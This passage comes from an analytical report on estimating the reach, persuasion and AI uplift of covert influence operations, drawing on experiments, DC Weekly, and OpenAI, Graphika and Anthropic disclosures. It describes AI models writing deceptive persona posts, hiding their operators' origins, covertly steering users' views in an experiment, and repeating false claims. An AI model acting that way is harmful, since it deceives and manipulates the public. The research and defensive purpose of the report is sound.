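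Before any statistical adjustment, comparing 44 people with 1,106 gives a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Surveying people twice improves precision, but the result is still stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones. Bail and colleagues also used survey data from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. They again found no effect, but the only outcome they tested in this data was how respondents described their own ideology. Twitter had suspended many of the agency's accounts before the main study began, and Bail and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the agency affected the 2016 election.

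In contrast, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) suggests that Russian trolling affected the 2016 election odds. The Russian accounts in Twitter's main data release posted about 35 per cent less on Russian holidays such as Victory Day. American politics has no obvious reason to change on those dates, so they provide a natural experiment in which the amount of trolling varies almost at random. On 15 such holidays before the 2016 election, the Republicans' chance of winning, as implied by prices on the betting market PredictIt, was about one percentage point lower than on surrounding days, and the Democrats' chance was about one point higher. There was no such shift on American holidays.

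This design avoids the selection problem because it doesn't compare people who saw the posts with people who didn't. It can also pick up effects that spread through the press. But with only 15 dates, a few pieces of campaign news that happened to coincide with them could produce the same pattern. Almond and colleagues found no effect on odds for the 2020 election, although their data came from years before the vote. Betting prices also reflect gamblers' expectations, which can change without any voter changing sides.

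The two results may be compatible, because a small shift in votes can noticeably change the odds in a close race. If the forecast of the winner's lead has a standard deviation of 4 points, a change of 0.01 in the probability of winning corresponds to about a tenth of a point in the lead. The holiday effect could therefore be real but far too small for a survey of 1,496 people to detect.

None of these operations was AI-enabled, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of one that was. Murero warns that "limited direct evidence should not be mistaken for evidence of absence". Repeating the Twitter study would be harder now that researchers have less access to X's data.

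### Randomised experiments

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who sees a message. With enough participants, those who see it and those who don't will be nearly alike in every other way, so a difference in their answers most likely comes from the message. Sending real propaganda to voters during an election would be unethical, so most such experiments take place inside surveys.

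In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an early experiment with 8,221 American adults, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, write articles making the same points. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Of those who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with such claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

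GPT-3 is obsolete, and the size of both effects partly reflects the study's method. Few people know anything about Saudi funding for a border wall, so readers asked about it right after reading an article have little other information to draw on. Opinions about a presidential candidate are based on years of news and are harder to change.

Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was just as persuasive. In a second experiment, on three issues, chatbots were no more persuasive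 than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment from late summer 2024, in which over 2,300 Americans rated Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100 and then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, while Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, notes that the effect was larger than that of the average political ad, and that about a third of it remained a month later.

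*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Further training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The more persuasive models won people over mostly by giving them more information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour.

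These results show that a chatbot can change people's minds when they argue with it. Most documented influence operations instead publish articles and comments that people may not notice.

### From a survey to a feed

Researchers call the survey method forced exposure because participants must read the article or finish the chat to be paid. Someone scrolling through a feed can skip a post, which also competes with everything else in the feed and may appear next to a rebuttal. Participants answer the survey questions within minutes, whereas an election may be months away. They also differ from the audience that an operation reaches. Researchers can show a pro-Trump message to Harris voters, whereas the agency's tweets mostly went to Republicans. Participants in the candidate experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have affected the results.

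In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this gap directly. They built a general-purpose AI assistant, which 3,160 people used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Other users had an ordinary assistant throughout, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position, as in a normal survey experiment.

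| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no question, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the explanation is that the assistant rarely raised basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, the subject came up in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users the assistant was supposed to persuade never encountered it.

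The rarity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The users with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The assistant typically wrote 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

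Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company steers its own chatbot, which is not how influence operations usually work. A comment in a feed is like the quiet version of that steering in that it is short, unrequested and surrounded by other content. But strangers' comments could have a smaller effect, because participants had come to trust the chatbot more over four weeks of use, or a larger one, because a network of fake accounts can repeat a message many more times and make it seem popular.

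Chen and colleagues relied on expert guesses to estimate how much of the effect measured in their survey would remain if the same message ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked gave a median answer of 14 per cent, but the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent.

### People reached, effect and persistence

An investigator who knows roughly how many people saw an operation's content can combine that figure with the experimental evidence:

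people changed = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that persists

Chen and colleagues used an estimate of this kind for YouTube advertising. They began with the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks and, to be cautious, multiplied it by the lowest of the experts' discount factors, 1 per cent, which left 0.05 points. A month's campaign could reach 42 million viewers, so it would win about 21,000 votes. The same calculation gives 294,000 votes with the median factor of 14 per cent and 1.26 million with the highest, so the result varies sixtyfold depending on this one uncertain factor.

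The number of people an influence operation reaches is also uncertain. Suppose that an operation's posts have 200,000 views and that 40 per cent come from its own network, leaving 120,000 from real people. If each person saw the posts four times, the operation reached 30,000 people. If the posts change the opinions of 2 per cent of them, 600 people change their minds. If half of the effect lasts, 300 people still think differently some weeks later.

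Half is a reasonable guess. About 40 per cent of the effect on support for lower tuition fees survived five weeks, and about a third of the effect on candidate ratings survived a month. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment about social media in which about 60 per cent survived three weeks. The effect per person is much less certain, so it makes sense to try several values:

| Effect, in percentage points | Minds changed at first | Minds still changed later | Share of 10 million voters |
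|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 0.00075% |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 0.0015% |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 750 | 0.0075% |

No opinion poll would detect any of these changes. A poll of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about 3 points, a thousand times the 0.003-point change in the 2-point case. When opinion is about evenly split, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two polls requires roughly 3.92 ÷ *d*² people in each poll. For a difference of 0.003 points (*d* = 0.00003), each poll would need about 4.4 billion people. The 5-point case would need about 700 million, still far more than the country's 10 million voters.

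Polling the operation's audience wouldn't help much. After half the effect has faded, readers differ from similar non-readers by 1 point. By the formula, detecting that difference requires about 39,000 people in each group, but the operation reached only 30,000. Asking the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but an investigator would first have to find readers, and a random sample of 1,000 voters would include about three.

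So unchanged polls don't show whether an operation of this size had an effect. The estimate is more useful as a check on alarming claims. Even on the generous assumptions that the 150,000 views of the most-seen Rybar tweet all came from different real people, and that the tweet had a 5-point effect of which half lasted, it would have changed the minds of about 3,750 people.

The formula can be badly wrong when an operation reaches many people unevenly. For the 32 million Americans who might have seen a Russian tweet in 2016, a 2-point effect, half of which lasts, gives 320,000 changed minds. But if 63 per cent of users had at least one exposure and a tenth of all users had 98 per cent of the exposures, about five out of six of the people reached shared the remaining 2 per cent. Most of them were exposed to a handful of posts in eight months, which can't have the same effect as an article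 that someone has agreed to read. An investigator should estimate the effect on heavy and light readers separately, and use a much smaller effect for the light ones.

The candidate experiment measured movement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an average shift of 2 points doesn't mean that 2 in 100 people changed their vote. If a hundred Harris voters each raise their rating of Trump from 20 to 22, the average rises by 2 points even if all of them still vote for Harris.

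An operation may also reach people when others repeat its story. Suppose a newspaper briefly mentions the story in the example above to 400,000 readers, with an effect of only a fifth of a percentage point. That would change 800 minds, more than the 600 changed by the posts, so an estimate based on the operation's own views would miss more than half of the total. Investigators therefore need to trace breakout before they multiply reach by effect.

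### Tracing the spread of a story

Some researchers have used causal methods to study breakout itself. In *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020) used a method they call network causal inference to examine how much less a story would have spread if a particular account had not taken part.

Researchers applied the method to the 2017 French presidential election, using about 28 million tweets from the month before the vote. Software sorted the tweets by topic, and the researchers picked out unproven allegations about Emmanuel Macron and offshore accounts. They linked Twitter accounts that had retweeted one another on the subject. The English-language network contained 1,897 accounts.

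An account's impact is the following average over all *N* accounts in the network:

impact of account *j* = (1/*N*) × the sum over every account *i* of [tweets by *i* if *j* spreads the story − tweets by *i* if *j* does not]

Only one of the two quantities in the brackets can be observed, so a statistical model has to estimate the other. The model predicts how often each account tweets the story based on whether the account is a source, how popular it is, and how much of the story reaches it from other accounts, directly or through intermediaries. It also includes the community each account belongs to, because people with similar politics tend to post the same stories even if they never influence one another. Without that adjustment, the method would credit an account with tweets that its neighbours would have posted anyway.

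The results can differ sharply from simple counts of tweets and retweets. "Pamela_Moore13", a persona of the Internet Research Agency, posted 10 tweets on the allegations and got 31 retweets. Another account posted 12 and got 15, a fairly similar total, but the model estimated an impact of 1.65 for the Russian persona and 0.41 for the other account. An impact of 1.65 means the average account in the network posted 1.65 more tweets about the story than it would have without the persona. The Russian state broadcaster RT America, with 386,000 followers, scored 1.55.

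This is a better measure of spread than likes or retweets, because it includes a counterfactual. But it still depends on the model. If two accounts post the same story because their owners both saw it on television, and the adjustments don't capture this, the method may count the coincidence as influence. Smith and colleagues confirmed from outside sources that some of the high-scoring accounts belonged to known operations, but that doesn't confirm the size of the scores. The method also measures the number of tweets, which doesn't show how many people came to believe the story.

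### Simulated audiences

A simulation can run the same events with and without an influence operation, which is impossible in a real election. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of AI agents. In the main tests, 10,000 agents played ordinary users, called civilians, and another 1,000 ran a covert campaign through public accounts. A matched run had the same civilians but no campaign. The researchers repeated each comparison 13 times.

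The researchers gave every simulated civilian a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude, such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model judged how relevant and persuasive it was and in which direction it would shift the attitude. A fixed rule then calculated the change in the civilian's score by multiplying several numbers, including the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source, the model's confidence and an update rate the researchers chose. Compared with runs without a campaign, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points, while trust in public institutions fell by 0.34.

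All three changes were statistically significant, but the test shows only that the simulator produces them consistently. The size of the changes depends on the simulator's settings. For example, if a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the civilian trusts its source at 0.4, the judge's confidence is 0.5, the update rate is 0.1 and every other factor is 1, the score moves by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.01. Doubling the update rate would double the effect of each such post, even though nothing about real people had changed. The campaign was also far more prominent than most real ones. It had one operator for every ten civilians, and nearly half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator's account.

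Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is still useful for tasks such as tracing which posts reached which civilians or testing how a campaign might adapt after a setback. The researchers propose checking the AI judge against human judgements. This would make its ratings more credible but would not show how much a post changes someone's mind. They could set the update rate using a field experiment such as the one on basic income. The estimate of persuasion would then come from the experiment, and the simulation would show how the posts spread.

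## What the AI added

To find out how much of an operation's influence came from AI, investigators have to estimate the uplift, which is what the operators gained by using AI. Even a perfect estimate of how many people the operation influenced would not be enough. Operators can gain in at least six ways.

| Form of uplift | What improves | In the harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| More output | The operators produce more | Forty articles instead of fifteen |
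| Lower cost | The same work takes less money or labour | The firm hires no translators |
| Better language | The text has fewer errors and sounds more local | The fake fishermen use the island's own idioms |
| Wider range | The operation covers more topics or languages | The fake newspaper also covers schools and football |
| More persuasion | Each reader's views change more | Readers' support for the harbour falls by 5 points instead of 4 |
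| Larger audience | More real people see the content | 10 per cent of islanders read the newspaper instead of 7.5 per cent |

The first four concern the operators' work, and the last two concern the public. In the harbour example, the newspaper lowered support by 5 points among a tenth of the islanders, or half a point across the island. With human translators instead of a chatbot, it would have lowered support by 4 points among 7.5 per cent of them, or 0.3 points across the island. AI therefore accounts for 0.2 points. If the chatbot had only raised the number of articles from fifteen to forty, and the same people had read the newspaper with the same effect, AI would have had no effect on support, although the firm would have had more articles to show its client.

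### A website that switched to AI

Researchers can seldom observe the same operation with and without AI, but *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a case that comes close. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists and a professional publishing template. It helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. The best known was that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

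Most of the site's articles were ordinary news that made the site look like a working newspaper. Until September 2023, the operators copied them almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From 20 September, they instead used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers know this because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One article included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Other notes described the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone towards NATO. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

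The researchers collected nearly every post from before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November. They compared the site before and after its operators adopted AI, assuming that it would otherwise have carried on much as before. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits separate trends to the weeks before and after the switch to AI and measures the gap between them at the switch.

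After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active earlier period. The study's totals imply a rise from roughly 65–80 articles a day to 160–195, depending on how much the site published during a slump just before the switch.

Part of the design is strong. The date of the switch comes from the text of the articles, so the researchers could not have picked whichever date gave the largest jump in output. The comparison also keeps the website and its purpose the same, unlike a comparison between two operations.

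The first weak point is that output had fallen substantially in the two months before the switch. Comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain, so Wack and colleagues used the busier earlier months for their main figure, but they don't know why output fell. If the operators cut back while they built the new system, adopting AI temporarily reduced their output. If they had lost staff and hired replacements in September, the new staff could explain some of the rise.

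The news also changed. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, 17 days after the switch, so the war in Gaza was under way for 55 of the 72 days in the AI period. An outlet that covers international politics would probably have published more in those weeks anyway. Analysts could test this by looking only at the 17 days between the switch and the attack, or by checking whether output also jumped at a similar site that did not adopt AI.

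Copying an article takes hardly any time, so it is not clear why a model that rewrites articles should speed up the work. Wack and colleagues suggest that the operators had been short of suitable material. Only a few sites published stories with the slant they wanted, but the model could add that slant to a mainstream article or translate a Russian one. The scoring may also have saved the operators time. But operators who build a system like this usually automate the collecting and posting as well, and ordinary software can do both. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. The change was abrupt, so AI probably explains much of the increase, but the figure of 2.4 includes the effects of everything that changed in September 2023.

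The study cannot give a figure for cost because nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on it or what they were paid. If the same number of people had run the site throughout, the labour per article would have fallen by 58 per cent.

### Range and persuasion

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical method that groups words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

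H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and one that mixes topics scores higher. The average rose 55 per cent, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 afterwards. It also rose for every other number of topics the researchers tried.

However, this kind of average measures how mixed the individual articles are, and a website can cover many topics without mixing them within an article. With natural logarithms, a site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, has an average entropy of 0. A site with 28 articles that are all half about guns and half about crime has an average of 0.69, even though it covers only two topics. A model that inserts a cynical remark about Ukraine aid into a story about the tax authorities would also raise the score without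 adding a new subject to the site.

The change in sources is the better evidence for a wider range, since Fox News and Russian state media together cover more subjects than a few hyperpartisan sites. The researchers also had a separate language model score how strongly each article concerned certain subjects, and compared June with October 2023. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for articles that mentioned Israel or Ukraine. These results show that the site's subjects changed, but not that the operators intended the change. The researchers say it could have been an accident of adopting AI.

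To measure persuasion, the researchers ran a survey experiment. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, which kept the subject the same. They agreed on the main claim of each article. They recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation, and kept 880 after dropping those who rushed through the survey or failed an attention check. Participants read articles from one period or the other, rated their agreement with the main claim from 1 to 5, and rated the website's credibility on a similar scale.

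Both sets of articles raised readers' agreement substantially above that of people who had not read them. The articles from before the switch were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). This implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so the researchers can rule out a large change in credibility for these twenty articles. But with only ten articles from each period, one unusually good or bad article could have hidden a difference that a larger sample would have shown.

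The operators had copied their earlier articles from partisan outlets, so the survey compared GPT-3's rewriting with the work of professional writers of slanted news. GPT-3, an early model, could slant other people's articles and make them about as persuasive as those. The gain in persuasion could be much larger for operators who can't write fluent English and would otherwise write the articles themselves.

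GPT-3 is long obsolete, and newer models could do better. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that models now out-persuade professional debaters in experiments, with no sign of a comparable effect outside them.

### The audience for the yacht story

Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people DC Weekly reached. Two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, have since measured how much attention the wider Russian campaign received, and described the results to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Linvill and Warren followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, such as the yachts and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery for his wife. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so they could count the posts on X that named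 both and be fairly sure the campaign had caused them. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up, on average, about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy.

That is a large share, and the weeks before each story are a good baseline. The count presumably includes posts from influencers who worked with the campaign and from people who mocked the story, so it measures attention rather than belief.

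It also measures the effect of the whole campaign, and AI's part in that may have been small. Influencers spread the invented stories, while DC Weekly's AI-written articles mostly provided background that made the site look real to anyone who clicked through. Without AI, the operators would probably have kept copying articles, which had already given them a plausible-looking site. To estimate how much AI increased the audience, researchers would have to show that the stories spread further because the site published 170 articles a day instead of 70, and few of the people who shared the yacht story are likely to have noticed that difference.

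### OpenAI's statement of May 2024

In announcing its first report on influence operations, OpenAI wrote that the five operations it had disrupted had used its models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their operators could have managed alone. But it said the operations had apparently not gained any meaningful audience or engagement by using its services. The full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), makes the same distinction between "effort and effect".

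Saying what the operations gained from ChatGPT means comparing them with the same operations without it. OpenAI's evidence for each operation is mainly that engagement was low, and only some of the operations have an earlier record to compare that with.

| Operation | OpenAI's evidence in 2024 | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (Russia) | Very few comments on Telegram had likes or replies | None, because nobody had reported on the operation before |
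| Doppelganger (Russia) | Upvotes came mainly from its own accounts, and real users called its posts fake | Earlier reports by Meta, Microsoft and others |
| Spamouflage (China) | No blog, article or account had many real followers or reactions, and some posts had apparently been viewed only by OpenAI's investigators | A public record since 2019 |
| International Union of Virtual Media (Iran) | Accounts on three social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers | A public record since 2018, before takedowns shrank it |
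| Zero Zeno (the Israeli firm Stoic) | Almost no engagement except from its own accounts, and a YouTube channel with one video and no views | A few months of earlier research |

OpenAI made the comparison explicitly only for Spamouflage. Very little of that network's activity had ever reached real people, and AI did not seem to have changed this. The Iranian case shows why an earlier record is not always enough to judge AI's effect. Social media companies had repeatedly removed the group's accounts, and the FBI had seized its web domains, so its audience had probably shrunk for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if ChatGPT had helped it win readers, a comparison of 2018 with 2024 would probably have shown a decline.

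But the statement can be right without any baseline. The uplift in audience is the audience with AI minus the audience without it, so it can't be larger than the audience with AI. If a comment had twelve real views, AI added at most twelve. Low engagement therefore limits how many readers AI can have added, however much labour it saved, and for the posts that OpenAI found, that limit was very low.

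The ceiling applies only to those posts. OpenAI acknowledged that it does not always know how people distribute the content its models produce, and that Meta and X had already disabled many of Zero Zeno's accounts. The ceiling also becomes less useful as audiences grow. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels had far larger followings, so a similar claim about them would need a real comparison.

OpenAI had the material for one such comparison in the Spamouflage case. The network's accounts on X posted both AI-generated comments and posts in clumsy English that people seemed to have written themselves. One account posted an AI-generated text on 19 April 2024 and an apparently human-written one on 22 April. Comparing the two kinds of post on the same accounts would remove differences in followers and reputation. But both kinds probably had close to zero views, which is too few to show which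 text was better. Investigators would learn more from accounts that have an audience, such as the one with 600,000 followers that posted a ChatGPT-written tweet for the Rybar network.

AI can also reduce an operation's audience. Bad Grammar's operators published messages in which the model refused their request, and the Iranian group's website displayed one of the model's replies among its article tags. Any reader who noticed would have known the text was AI-generated.

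OpenAI's staff later made the same distinction between efficiency and results. In October 2024, Ben Nimmo told Axios that experiments with AI had not led to "meaningful breakthroughs" in building audiences. A year later, according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*, his colleague Michael Flossman described what AI had added across every kind of misuse in that year's report as "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

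### Forecasts and older operations as baselines

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025) reviews nine operations and reaches a similar conclusion about audiences but a different one about quality. Graphika found that AI had helped the operations produce more content faster, but that the content remained poor, with bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and watermarks left on generated images. One Chinese network, which republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as if they were independent, left CGTN's logo on some of its pictures.

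OpenAI saw fewer language errors and Graphika saw poor grammar because they used different baselines. OpenAI compared the operators' texts with what the same people could have written unaided, while Graphika compared them with what experts had expected. Those expectations come from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), in which researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring in more operators, larger campaigns, more credible content and operations that were harder to discover. Text can be better than the operators could have written unaided and still fall well short of that forecast, so Graphika's comparison is a fair test of the forecast but does not measure uplift.

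Its sample may also make AI look less useful than it is. Researchers tend to find operations that make mistakes, such as leaving a prompt in a headline. If some operators use AI well enough to avoid detection, as the forecast predicted, no study of documented operations will include them.

Two of the nine cases fit badly with the conclusion about limited reach. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had produced over 4,500 videos with AI-generated narration by 2023. The videos had 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 each, and the channels had 730,000 subscribers. Graphika discounts these figures because the videos had few comments, many of them probably fake. That is a reasonable suspicion, but people often watch videos without commenting. If even a tenth of the views were real, the audience was far larger than that of most operations OpenAI has described. AI may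 well explain much of this reach, because paying people to narrate 4,500 videos would have been expensive enough to make the project unattractive.

The other case is CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Graphika reports minimal engagement with its posts, but also notes that the French agency VIGINUM found the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if most posts draw little engagement and a few stories spread widely.

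OpenAI used a third baseline in October 2026. According to Antoniuk, the company wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations in that month's report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This comparison of methods suggests that the operators could have run much the same operations without AI, since others had done so, but it does not show how many articles they would have placed. Because the two operations received the highest ratings in the report, one cannot argue that their audience was too small for AI to have added much.

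### When better language leads to more readers

Fluent text often has no advantage on social media, where the main obstacle is that nobody follows the account. But editors read what strangers send them and reject what is badly written, so an article may need fluent English to reach an audience at all. This may have mattered for the Iranian operators, who wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and had ChatGPT polish their English articles and pitches. Suppose editors would have accepted one in twenty pitches in clumsy English and four in twenty in fluent English. AI would then have quadrupled the number of published articles without making any of them more persuasive. OpenAI could estimate this effect if it knew how many pitches had failed and how earlier pitches written without AI had fared.

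The Burke Institute case shows how AI changed the language of one operation. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts in English and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website did not use OpenAI's models, and one article there called the German governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI also found a supposedly American Telegram channel that promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". But the fluent posts drew few views, while the channels with clumsy descriptions had thousands of followers. The channels may have had other advantages, so this does not show that bad English helps, only that it was not what limited the operation's reach.

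In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), a study of ordinary users, posts that scored higher for AI use received more reactions and comments than other posts by the same author. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely it is that AI wrote the post, or how much of it AI wrote. Comparing posts by the same author removes differences between authors, such as follower count, so the design is useful for studying influence operations. The posts still differed in other ways, because the AI-assisted ones were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment or share. People may also use AI for the posts they care about most. An influence operation with no real followers might get none of this extra engagement.

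A simulation could separate these effects. Olejnik and colleagues compared runs with and without a whole campaign. A third run, in which the operators posted only as much as people could write by hand, would show how much of the campaign's effect depended on AI's extra output.

AI can also enlarge an operation's audience when people other than the operators use it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. People who had never seen the video could have got those claims from a source they trusted. The usual definition of uplift excludes this gain because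 it came from the public's use of AI, and reviewing the operators' prompts would not reveal it.

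## Operations that do not need a large audience

Some influence operations need to reach only a handful of people, unlike a fake video about a Senate candidate, which has to reach many voters to matter. Operators may target an official, a journalist or a witness whose decisions affect many others. Or they may run fake personas that stay in a community for months, until real members treat them as acquaintances.

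Suppose three of the island's seven councillors support the harbour, three oppose it and one is undecided. One of the firm's fake fishermen starts writing to the undecided councillor. He asks about her family, and after two months mentions that he is afraid for his fishing grounds. If his letters raise the chance that she votes against the harbour from 50 to 60 per cent, they cut the harbour's chance of approval by 10 points. The firm's public campaign moved support by half a point. An investigator who counted reactions to the firm's posts would miss the letters, because nobody can like or share them.

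Even if few people engage with an operation's public posts, a private message can strongly affect the person who receives it, and that person's decision can matter a great deal.

However, a long relationship does not guarantee persuasion, as Velez and colleagues found with an assistant that argued quietly. A fake fisherman who chats about football for a year may gain the islanders' trust without changing any votes.

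### Influence as a service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes the best-documented operation built on relationships. An unidentified operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients outside the United States. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Anthropic had identified at least four campaigns. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security with Europeans or cultural identity with Iranians, supported Albanian political figures, or praised development projects and politicians in Kenya. Anthropic thought the themes were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm who the clients were.

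The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views, and kept a structured record of its characteristics, past interactions and assigned themes. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on the client's aims. Claude wrote any comments in the persona's voice and language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the pictures. When someone accused an account of being a bot, its instructions were to answer with humour or sarcasm.

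Ordinary bots are often easy to spot because they react to everything or repeat themselves. A persona that ignores most posts and has a record of earlier exchanges is harder to spot, and it can build a relationship with another user. The operator also had the personas take moderate positions, and preferred lasting engagement to viral posts.

Anthropic reported that the fake accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and that nothing had gone viral. "Engaged with" may describe only what the fake accounts did. A persona that likes a stranger's post has engaged with the stranger, who may not have noticed. Suppose 100 personas approached 30,000 people and 2 per cent of those people replied more than once. That would make 600 relationships, or six per persona, and the 600 would be a much better guide to the operation's influence than the 30,000.

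The Breakout Scale would put this operation in Category Two whether real users ignored its personas or came to trust them. Anthropic concluded that investigators also needed ways to evaluate how operations build relationships and integrate into communities.

### Anthropic's cases in 2026

Anthropic still used the Breakout Scale to rate the influence operations in its September 2026 report. The lowest rating, One, went to a Kenyan campaign that produced tweets in batches of 50 and praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The highest, Four, went to a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic whose material went out daily on an FM radio station. Anthropic found that the operations that used state media had the widest real audiences.

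Some of the ratings do not follow Nimmo's rules. Anthropic rated the operator in Bangladesh Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. It rated the French agency's network Category Two for activity on websites and X without breakout. Both are Category Two by Nimmo's definitions.

Two of the cases show more clearly what the scale misses. Anthropic linked the first, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It included about 300 fake influencer accounts that attacked the Muslim Brotherhood, and Anthropic rated it Three because it was active on several platforms. But the same operator also:

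- wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council, with no mention of the Emirates;
- set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one;
- compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament;
- prepared dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

The operator wanted the testimony to look like the words of independent local witnesses. If it was convincing, an audience of a few dozen diplomats would have been enough. Anthropic's account of what happened is inconsistent. Its list of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but Anthropic writes in the case study that it could not confirm that any testimony had reached its intended audience. The Council broadcasts its sessions, so an investigator with the drafts could check whether anyone read them out.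 It would be harder to show that a delegation changed its position as a result.

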